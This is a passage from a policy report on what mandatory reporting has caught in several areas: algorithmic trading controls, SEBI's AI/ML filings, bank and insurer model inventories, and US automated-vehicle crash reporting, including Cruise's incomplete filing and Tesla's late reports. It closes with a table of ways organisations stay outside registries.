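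The routine work of Chinese futures exchanges gives a better idea of what they catch. The Shanghai Futures Exchange handled 73 cases of abnormal trading in December 2025, according to its *Notice On Self-Regulation Information In December 2025* (2026). In 43 of them, traders had bought from themselves, and in 28 they had repeatedly cancelled orders. That month, the China Financial Futures Exchange (CFFEX, 2026) handled 7 cases of frequent cancellation and 14 in which clients had exceeded trading limits. It temporarily barred 8 clients in the first group and all 42 in the second from opening new positions.

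Some of these traders may have placed their orders by hand, but exchanges detect this kind of behaviour in their own records. An exchange can recognise a trade between two accounts as a self-trade only if it knows that the same person controls both.

### What supervisors found in the self-assessments

Self-assessments are meant to reveal weak controls before they cause an accident. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked the latest ones from ten firms that trade with their own money. It read them with their supporting documents, then requested more data and met the firms. The FCA reported the results in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

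All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had complete inventories of their algorithms. Many of the inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it and where it traded. The firms' self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review.

The FCA also found that some firms had not assessed their compliance with whole parts of the rules, such as those on outsourcing IT. Others had outdated policies or had been slow to fix faults they had identified themselves. Some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some considered market abuse mainly when monitoring completed trades rather than when testing new algorithms. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders.

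Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the supplier to test them, and in some cases had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed them. Dutch agencies had similar gaps in their knowledge of software they had bought.

These count as catches because the FCA found missing information and weak procedures by reading documents that firms had to write. They are more serious than the empty fields in government registers, because poor testing can let a faulty algorithm into the market. But the FCA did not report finding an algorithm that behaved differently from its description, and did not describe running any algorithm or comparing the self-assessments with the firms' orders. The sample of ten firms is also too small to show how common the weaknesses are.

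The follow-up again relied partly on the firms' word. The FCA gave each of the ten firms individual feedback. It also used "attestations" with two of them, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its answer to a freedom-of-information request. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has met a requirement or will do so.

National regulators in the EU may judge the same self-assessment differently. In February 2026, ESMA published guidance for them on areas where their supervision had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing, governance and the outsourcing of trading systems (ESMA, 2026). CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says the guidance is not binding and that regulators can ignore it without explaining why.

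### Regulation AT and the source code

In December 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed a rule that would have given it access to trading algorithms themselves, not just descriptions of them. Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, would have required certain automated traders to register, install specified risk controls, keep their source code and give it to the CFTC on request. The CFTC would not have needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that a firm can challenge in court.

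The proposal followed two accidents. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes after an automated sale of futures. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

Trading firms and exchanges objected to almost every part of Regulation AT. They sent 54 comment letters on the first version, 19 more after a public meeting, and 27 on the revised version of November 2016. They opposed registration and access to source code, and argued that the prescribed controls were too rigid, overlapped, and cost more than they were worth. The revision cut the number of levels at which the controls applied from three to two and changed the source code provisions, but the industry still objected.

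The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency also rejected the idea of making new classes of traders register and of demanding source code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert considered the source code requirement the worst part. He also objected to the assumption that automated trading is riskier than other electronic trading, and to a list of controls that would have stayed as it was in 2015 while technology changed. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the demand for source code "likely unconstitutional".

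The two dissenters defended that demand only weakly. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest was worth keeping. Rostin Behnam argued that objections to a few ideas were no reason to discard the whole proposal. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when data traffic from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly grew tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory controls could have prevented the episode.

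The CFTC proposed three short principles for exchanges in place of Regulation AT. Exchanges would have to have rules to prevent and limit disruptions, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions, which is a form of incident reporting. The law firm Davis Polk expected traders to support the new proposal because it was far narrower (*CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, 2020).

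Regulation AT failed because of its cost, its rigidity and the secrecy of the code, so nobody learned whether reading the code would have worked. The Knight Capital case gives some reason to doubt it. A technician had installed new software on seven servers but forgotten the eighth, where old code began sending orders by mistake. An inspector could have read the new program, found it sound and missed the danger, because finding it required checking what was running on each server. Source code would probably be more useful after an accident, when investigators know what to look for, but by then they could usually get it with a subpoena.

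### Do order data catch more than descriptions?

In the available evidence, no firm's description of its trading strategy led to the discovery of misconduct or an accident. The Shenzhen exchange saw Lingjun's sales in its trading data, and Citigroup's error was visible in share prices. Newspapers drew SEBI's attention to Jane Street, but SEBI built its case from orders and positions. This is partly because the rules prohibit disturbing or manipulating the market, so the evidence of an offence is in what a firm did there. Few firms would also describe a strategy as manipulation in a filing.

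However, the comparison somewhat understates what descriptions catch, because a fault that a firm quietly repaired after the FCA's feedback will never be listed as a case alongside Lingjun. Order data also reveal a missing safeguard only after something has gone wrong. If a 2021 review had flagged Citigroup's warning system, the crash might not have happened, and there would have been no case to count.

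There is much less evidence for labels. They did not alert the regulator in any of these cases, and neither the Chinese exchanges, in their notices on Lingjun, nor SEBI, in its chronology, credited them with a discovery. Labels probably have a narrower use: if a firm runs a hundred algorithms and one floods an exchange with orders, a label can show which one to switch off. They would have been little help with Jane Street, where SEBI had to establish which companies belonged together and why they traded as they did. Labels may have helped in investigations that regulators have not described, but it is unproven that they catch more than descriptions do.

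Order data also need interpretation. Jane Street told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI had found no manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). If Jane Street described the reports accurately, officials looked at much the same trades and reached opposite conclusions within a few months. The later team may have been more thorough, comparing the firm's trades in shares, futures and options minute by minute, or the trades may have been legitimate, as Jane Street argues.

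Once a regulator has identified a scheme, it can search for the same pattern elsewhere. SEBI may have done this in September 2026, when it acted against two related Indian entities. It alleges that they used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of less-traded shares and profit from options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026).

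## What do financial regulators learn when firms must report their use of AI?

SEBI built its case against Jane Street from trading data, but since 2019 it has also required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report their AI systems, including those that never place an order. *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019), the circular that introduced the requirement for brokers, gives two reasons. SEBI wanted an inventory of AI in the Indian markets to prepare for making policy, and it worried that firms would promise investors financial gains from systems that nobody could easily check.

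The first circular, of 4 January 2019, also covered depository participants, the firms through which investors hold shares electronically. Later that month SEBI added exchanges, clearing corporations (which settle trades) and depositories (which record who owns which shares). It added mutual funds in May. SEBI left out investment advisers, although Finsec Law Advisors' *Monitoring the use of AI and ML technologies by market participants* suggested SEBI might add them later. SEBI's example of AI for investors was the "robo advisor", software that recommends investments. Brokers had to report using such software, but separately registered investment advisers using the same program did not.

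### Which systems count

SEBI lists six kinds of technology and says the list is not complete. Language processing, neural networks and machine learning are what most people would expect. The other three are much looser. They are software that uses statistical rules of thumb instead of a fixed procedure, software that improves its settings through feedback, and any system that represents knowledge and "maintains a knowledge base". Read literally, the last category could include a searchable help manual.

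The test of the software's purpose is narrower. A system counts if a firm offers it to investors, uses it to spread investment advice or uses it for compliance. The AI must also be part of the advertised product or serve compliance or management. A broker that uses a neural network to trade its own money and advertises nothing could argue that it has nothing to report. But SEBI also tells every broker "offering or using" a listed technology to file, and order execution is one of the answers on the form. For mutual funds, SEBI added systems that a fund uses internally "for any other purpose". Since each firm classifies its own software, two brokers with the same program could reasonably give different answers.

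### What firms report and what reaches SEBI

For each AI system, a broker reports the name, the date of first use and the area of work, such as advice or checking customers' identities. It also reports whether the system places orders or manages investments, and whether an outside supplier helped to build it. The broker describes, in its own words, its claims about the AI and its safeguards against "abnormal behavior". It also says whether its system audit, a required check of a broker's technology, includes the AI.

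SEBI does not ask for test results, error rates, past failures or the number of customers affected. A broker could write only "human oversight" under safeguards, and the form would still be complete.

Brokers send their answers to an exchange within 15 days of the end of the reporting period. The exchange then has 15 days to send SEBI a combined table in a format SEBI prescribed. The table has columns for the firm, the system, its start date and its area of use, but none for the firm's claims or safeguards. The exchange passes on answers about those only if SEBI requests them, even though misleading claims were one of SEBI's reasons for collecting the reports.

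Where a system audit applies, the exchange adds its own answers on whether the auditor made adverse comments, whether anyone inspected the firm in the past year and whether the inspector found an irregularity. This is a form of verification, but the irregularity may have nothing to do with the AI. Every answer is a yes or a no, so SEBI would have to ask the exchange what was wrong.

Mutual funds report through their industry association, which must keep the information confidential. SEBI asks funds a better audit question than it asks brokers, because funds must give details of any adverse comment on the AI system itself. Exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories send their full forms directly to SEBI.

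### Fewer reports, but compulsory nil returns

Brokers filed every quarter until mid-2023. Those that use algorithmic trading software now file every six months and others once a year, a schedule that BSE (2025), one of India's two main stock exchanges, traces to a December 2023 notice. A broker that files once a year and started using a chatbot in early April 2025 had until 15 April 2026 to report it, rather than 15 July 2025 under the quarterly rule.

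The original circular required reports only from firms that used AI, so an exchange could not tell a broker without AI from one that had ignored the rule. The National Stock Exchange's circular *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026) requires a report from every broker that made even one trade during the period, with a "nil" return from those without AI. The exchange knows who traded, so it can find every missing report. But it cannot tell from the form whether a nil return is true, which is the problem California had with its state agencies.

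The exchanges now share reports, so a broker that belongs to more than one exchange files only with NSE. NSE's 2024 version of the circular set a small penalty for missing the deadline, 10,000 rupees (about $120) per period. By comparison, an exchange that fails to report a cybersecurity incident owes one million rupees, according to a June 2026 draft of SEBI's *Circular for Market Infrastructure Institutions on common Information Technology related provisions*. In October 2025 the exchanges adopted a common scale of penalties for brokers, which NSE's *Joint Press Release on Ease of Doing Business* (2025) presents as a way to make compliance easier.

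The June 2026 draft keeps the quarterly AI form for exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories, although SEBI is trying to reduce paperwork. SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology*, which accompanies the draft, proposes that exchanges stop sending SEBI their statistics on algorithmic trading, including action taken over malfunctioning algorithms, and publish them regularly on their websites instead. The public would still have no data from the AI reports.

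### What SEBI has published

The only published result of the reports seems to be a short table in SEBI's December 2024 board paper, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*. The table, which appeared after almost six years of reporting, lists the areas in which each type of firm uses AI but doesn't give the number of firms or systems. For brokers, it lists surveillance, order execution, identity checks and the prevention of money laundering.

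Six months later, SEBI's *Guidelines for responsible usage of AI/ML in Indian securities markets* (2025) described the use of AI again, this time based on firms' presentations to a working group. The brokers' uses now included chatbots, opening accounts, recommending products and estimating which products a customer is likely to want. None of these uses is in the brokers' row of the earlier table.

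SEBI called that table "indicative", so its staff may have shortened it. The brokers may also have started using some of these tools too recently to appear in it. But if the brokers had used the tools for some time without reporting them, a few meetings revealed more about the AI that customers deal with than years of forms did. SEBI and the exchanges could find out whether this happened by checking the old reports of the brokers that gave presentations.

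Parliament has not obtained figures either. In July 2026 a member asked the finance ministry whether the government had examined the growing use of AI in finance, including algorithmic trading. The ministry's answer, reprinted in TaxGuru's *Government Issues AI Governance Framework for Financial Sector* (2026), lists common uses and official guidelines but gives no figures and does not mention SEBI's reports.

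None of these documents gives the number of systems reported, or mentions a fault found through a report or a penalty for a false one. SEBI may still have found faults, and an exchange could have questioned a broker about its safeguards or charged dozens of late filers without announcing it. The reports also did some of what SEBI wanted. The board paper cites them as evidence that AI had spread into firms' core work and their dealings with investors, and argues that new rules were therefore necessary.

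The 2025 consultation suggests what SEBI thought was missing. Firms would have to share their models' accuracy results and the findings of independent audits. They might also have to name their AI suppliers, so that SEBI could see whether too many firms depended on the same one. For internal tools, such as those for compliance, firms would share accuracy results but not audit findings. These results would be far more useful for finding a defect than a description of safeguards, though firms would still measure the accuracy themselves. On 15 November 2026 SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that detailed guidelines would come soon, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

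### Liability for AI that firms buy

SEBI has meanwhile focused more on liability. In November 2024 it proposed making each firm solely responsible for the AI it uses, whether the firm built or bought it. The responsibility covers investors' data, compliance with the law and any output the firm relies on. Miglani, in *Accountability for AI and ML outcomes in regulated entities*, treats the proposal as adopted and argues that it does not go far enough.

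The rule gives a broker a reason to test a supplier's product itself. The British review of trading firms found that some had left this testing to the supplier. SEBI learns nothing new from the rule, however, and might hear of a failure only when customers complain. Investigators could then use an old AI report to compare the safeguards the broker described with the ones it had.

### Inventories that stay inside the bank

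North American bank supervisors rely on lists that banks keep themselves. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told US banks to keep an inventory of their models. They defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. That definition covers much machine learning, although the regulators were not writing about AI. The inventory should show what each model is for, whether it works properly, and who validated it and when. Examiners can pick a model from the list and ask for the test results.

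This gives an examiner much more to work with than the Indian form does, but the public learns very little, because US law keeps examination findings confidential. The best-known exception involves JPMorgan, which lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, months after it adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of the trades. The model was not AI. It relied on spreadsheets that staff copied figures into by hand, and it contained a calculation error. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had reported breached risk limits and the coming change of model to the OCC, and that the OCC had not followed up before the press reported on the trades.

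Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has included AI in its rules on model inventories, which take effect in May 2027 and apply to insurers as well as banks. But it and the country's financial consumer agency used questionnaires to collect the figures on AI they published in 2024. About half of the institutions were using AI in 2023, up from about 30 per cent in 2019.

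### Surveys and examinations of insurers

US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Groups of states have surveyed insurers about AI one line of business at a time:

| Insurers surveyed | Responses | Using AI, or planning or exploring it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 161 | 58% |

These percentages are easy to misread as current use, since an insurer that was only exploring AI counts too.

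State regulators are moving towards examining individual insurers' use of AI. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin under which insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI, and regulators may ask to see it along with records of testing. The NAIC has since drafted standard forms for examiners, which twelve states agreed to try out in 2026. Examiners would first find out how much AI an insurer uses, then request details of its high-risk systems and their data. This should save them from collecting long descriptions of low-risk chatbots.

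Colorado goes further by requiring life insurers to report regularly on how they govern algorithms that use outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records. Like an Indian broker filing a nil return, an insurer that uses no such data must say so, but a company officer must sign the statement.

### Britain's surveys

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about their use of AI every few years and publish the results, but they keep no standing registry of AI in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers responses from 118 firms. Three quarters were already using AI, and 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because it came from suppliers. Suppliers had provided a third of the reported applications, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of all those named. In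 2025, SEBI proposed collecting suppliers' names to measure this kind of dependence, for which the British regulators had already published a figure.

The surveys have weaknesses that a compulsory report avoids if firms without AI must also file one. Only 71 of the 168 firms the regulators approached in 2022 replied, and firms without AI had less reason to reply. Different firms answer each time, so changes between surveys may partly reflect who answered. The regulators also publish totals, which cannot show whether a particular bank's credit model is faulty, and they do not check the answers against the firms' software.

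Even so, the surveys have given the public the most usable findings about the market as a whole, though they have not uncovered a faulty system or a false filing. To find one, a supervisor has to read a firm's documents and question its staff, as the FCA did with ten trading firms. Bank examiners do similar work, but outsiders cannot judge how much they find.

India's reports identify individual systems but don't include the test results needed to judge them, and SEBI has not compiled statistics from the reports. Compiling them would be fairly easy because the exchanges already know how many brokers filed nil returns, how many of the reported systems place orders and how many came from a supplier.

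## What has mandatory crash reporting for automated vehicles caught?

In the United States, companies that make or operate automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Crashes trigger these reports, whereas Indian brokers describe their AI to SEBI on a schedule. NHTSA issued the requirement, Standing General Order 2021-01, on 29 June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The reports have since helped NHTSA open defect investigations, one of which led to a recall within four months.

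Manufacturers already had to tell NHTSA about some deaths and injuries, but only once a quarter and only when someone blamed a defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's justification for the order, the older reports did not identify vehicles with automation. NHTSA therefore could not have picked out a robotaxi crash from them.

### Which crashes companies have to report

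The reporting duties depend on who is supposed to be driving. Driver assistance, or "Level 2", can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human must pay attention throughout. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems. Automated driving, Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. A robotaxi prototype counts as automated driving even if an employee sits behind the wheel to take over.

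NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
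| Lesser damage in other crashes | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

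Companies classify their own systems here too, which causes some errors. NHTSA's web page on the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, says that companies have sometimes listed driver assistance as automated driving and automated driving as driver assistance.

### What changed in 2025

NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it from 16 June 2025. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal it when it took office, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Before the change, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report every automated driving crash, however small, and driver assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

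NHTSA justified the longer deadline by acknowledging that its staff often did not follow up for several days. It added that most companies contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. This means the reports add least in those cases. They should be most useful for minor crashes that companies would not otherwise raise with the agency and that reveal a fault only when examined together.

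Under the new damage threshold, an operator may no longer have to report a crash in which its robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind bumps it gently, although several such bumps would be good evidence of a braking fault. NHTSA also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, whereas India's exchanges have made such reports compulsory.

NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reports, down from an earlier estimate of 31,319, though part of the reduction comes from better estimates and more practice.

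### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped with her underneath, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

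The next day, Cruise filed the one-day report the order then required. It described the collision but not what the car did after it first stopped. The ten-day report, filed on 11 October, left out the same information. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement signed in September 2024, records the agency's position that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the earlier reports.

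NHTSA said it discovered the missing details after watching video from the car that it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The consent order shows that Cruise gave NHTSA the full recording on 3 October, before filing its misleading first report later that day.

Accounts differ on how much of the video California's officials saw. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* says the original video segment ended when the car first stopped. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the later movement from another government agency and then asked for the rest. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired concluded that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing all of it, and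 that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

The consequences came from several authorities:

- **Permit:** The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.
- **Recall:** In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- **Civil penalty:** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024.
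- **Criminal case:** In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.

The reporting duty caught a false filing but not the defect. Cruise's first two reports left out the dangerous part of the car's behaviour, and police and the emergency services already knew about the crash. The duty did give the authorities a specific written statement to compare with the video, and a legal basis for penalising Cruise for the discrepancy.

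The settlement also led Cruise to review its older reports and add details about the software's role or performance to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and nobody had publicly challenged the reports.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA noticed that Tesla had filed numerous reports of crashes several months or more after they happened, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. The agency opened an audit on 19 August 2025.

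NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla that October, lists about 120 possibly late reports. The agency asks when Tesla first learned of each crash, which systems had failed and whether any crashes were still unreported. Tesla had said it learned of some crashes from sources that are odd for a company with internet-connected cars, including a "data privacy request", an employee's verbal notification and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents.

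NHTSA can easily catch a late report because it contains the date of the crash, but the agency needs another source to find a missing one. In its letter, NHTSA cites an article in *The Independent* about a crash that killed four people and asks why Tesla had not reported it. Tesla had blamed a drunk driver. The article gave NHTSA reason to ask about the crash, but could not establish whether Tesla's software had been on.

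Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since then.

### From crash reports to investigations and recalls

The delays matter because NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into how FSD performs in glare, fog and other conditions that impair its cameras. In the document opening the case, NHTSA gave four crash reports as the reason. It later listed one of the four, number 13781-7181, as possibly filed late.

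In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a more thorough stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and gives report numbers for seven. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions revealed additional crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and warned the driver only immediately before impact, if at all.

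The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects impaired cameras. NHTSA does not claim that the report prompted the update, but given the timing, the two are very likely related. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also described gaps in its data that, in NHTSA's view, could have led it to report too few crashes. The agency is examining six more recent crash reports, and no recall has been reported from the case so far.

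On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which tests automated cars in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow ones or hit objects sticking out into the lane, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. On 20 August the agency received a recall of 223 vehicles whose software might change lanes without yielding, and Avride was to update them all by the end of the month (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*).

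Avride has to report crashes under the order. Only one of the crashes NHTSA described involved an injury, and it was minor, so the agency would have had little chance of hearing about most of them otherwise. If that is right, this is probably the best catch of any regime discussed so far, because routine filings revealed a pattern, an investigator examined it, and the company changed the product before anyone was seriously hurt.

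It is less clear what prompted other investigations. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The company is on the order's list, but NHTSA could also have learned of the crashes from police or car owners.

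The mandatory report may matter little when a crash is prominent. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA announced an investigation three days later, before Tesla's five-day deadline to report the crash had passed. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). It was therefore finding such crashes five years before the reporting order existed.

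### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash reporting rules miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi can delay a rescue by blocking a fire engine, but if it hits nothing, its operator has no crash to report.

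A petitioner sent NHTSA three links to videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. In October 2026, the agency opened a review of an estimated 1,000 vehicles to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. Members of the public supplied this evidence, which the Standing General Order could not have produced because it covers only crashes.

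### California's disengagement reports

California also tried to measure safety problems before they caused crashes. For about a decade, it required companies testing automated vehicles to report every "disengagement", meaning that the automated system switched off or a human took over for safety reasons. The companies also reported their test mileage, which totaled more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*.

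The takeover counts were hard to compare because companies had to use judgement in applying the definition. A takeover counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to step in. For example, a test driver might brake in case a cyclist swerves, and the cyclist then rides straight on. One company could count this as a safety takeover, while another could replay the scene in a simulator, find that its car would have braked in time and leave it out. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, used such simulations to assess its takeovers.

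Companies could also lower their figures by testing on easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, though longer waits would make the tests more dangerous. The reports covered only testing, not operations under a deployment permit, so the figures left out much of the most mature service.

The DMV replaced its rules on 28 April 2026. Companies will report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking instead (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*), along with notices that police issue when an automated vehicle breaks traffic law. Reporting these events depends less on a company's opinion of its own driver's reaction, because police write the notices and other road users can see a stranded car. The DMV can also now restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, which makes it easier to act on a worrying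 report without suspending the whole service. It is too early to tell whether the new metrics catch more.

### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

The federal data have the opposite weakness to California's disengagement reports. A crash is a fairly definite event, but NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The first has the lower crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5, but without the mileage it would look four times as dangerous.

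In its defence, Avride said that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. That may well be true, but nobody can check it from the federal crash data. NHTSA could ask for mileage, as it did in its settlement with Cruise, which had to report its vehicles and miles for each postal code. The general order doesn't require any company to do this.

Even a rate per mile would be misleading for driver assistance, because manufacturers differ in how many crashes they detect. If a car is connected to the internet, its maker can learn within minutes that an air bag inflated while the software was on. Another maker may hear of a similar crash only if the owner complains and mentions the software. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one detects 90 while the other detects 20, the first will appear to have more than four times as many. The order also requires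 companies to report new information but not to look for it, so a company that collects data poorly can avoid both work and embarrassment.

Roads also differ. If one system has ten crashes on empty motorways and another has ten over the same distance in central San Francisco, the equal counts don't show that the two systems are equally safe.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has withheld the accounts of its Austin robotaxi crashes, which numbered at least 14, according to Electrek. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla redacted.

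In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another death for which the details were redacted and Tesla's data showed the software was on. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more. Neither headline specifies whether the car was using Autopilot or the more ambitious FSD, the kind of detail the withheld version field would show. NHTSA can read the full reports and so can still find a defect, but the redactions prevent others from checking whether it has missed one.

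### Why crashes are easier to check

These reports have produced clearer catches than the government registers, mainly because a crash leaves evidence outside the company. There may be a damaged car, a police report, a hospital record, an insurance claim or another driver's video, any of which could expose a company that stays silent. The main reporting triggers, such as an air bag inflating, also leave little room for interpretation, whereas an official can argue that software is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

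NHTSA can also demand recordings and answers from companies, and it can order a recall when it finds a defect. Its investigation documents cite report numbers, so outsiders can trace some cases from a filing to an investigation, which they can't do for a Dutch register entry or an Indian broker's AI form.

Witnesses can establish that a Tesla hit a truck, but usually only Tesla's data can show whether its software was on. The order partly compensates by requiring companies to report crashes based on an allegation, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer's records, and the Tesla audit concerns a failure in those records. A frontier developer reporting that a model escaped its control could be in an even stronger position, because it might be the only witness to the whole event.

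## How do organisations stay outside a registry or report too little?

An organisation can stay outside a registry or report too little at any step from the legal definition to the finished filing. Most known cases follow one of seven routes, nearly all of which are lawful in some circumstances.

| Step | Route | Example | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Reading it narrowly | California agencies reported no high-risk systems, although one scored prisoners' risk of reoffending | If the reading is reasonable |
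| Self-classification | Choosing a low-risk label | Dutch agencies called most of their AI "minimal risk", which spares them most requirements | If the label is honest |
| Start of the duty | Remaining a pilot | The US Small Business Administration left a fraud-detection pilot out of its inventory | Only where the law exempts pilots |
| Responsibility | Leaving it to the supplier | Chinese app developers relied on the filing of the company whose model they used | Rarely |
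| Exemption | Claiming security or secrecy | Dutch agencies may withhold risk-selection programs that fraudsters could exploit | If the exemption applies |
| Submission | Filing late or leaving fields empty | Two thirds of the Dutch entries that auditors checked had no impact assessment | If the field is optional |
| Submission | Not filing at all | Resellers offered ChatGPT in mainland China without registering it | No |

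Organisations can easily abuse exemptions for pilots because a test and a permanent service can run the same software on the same people. If a ministry ran a fraud program on every new claim for three years, it would affect claimants in the same way whether or not the ministry called it a pilot. The EU's AI Act partly closes this loophole. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

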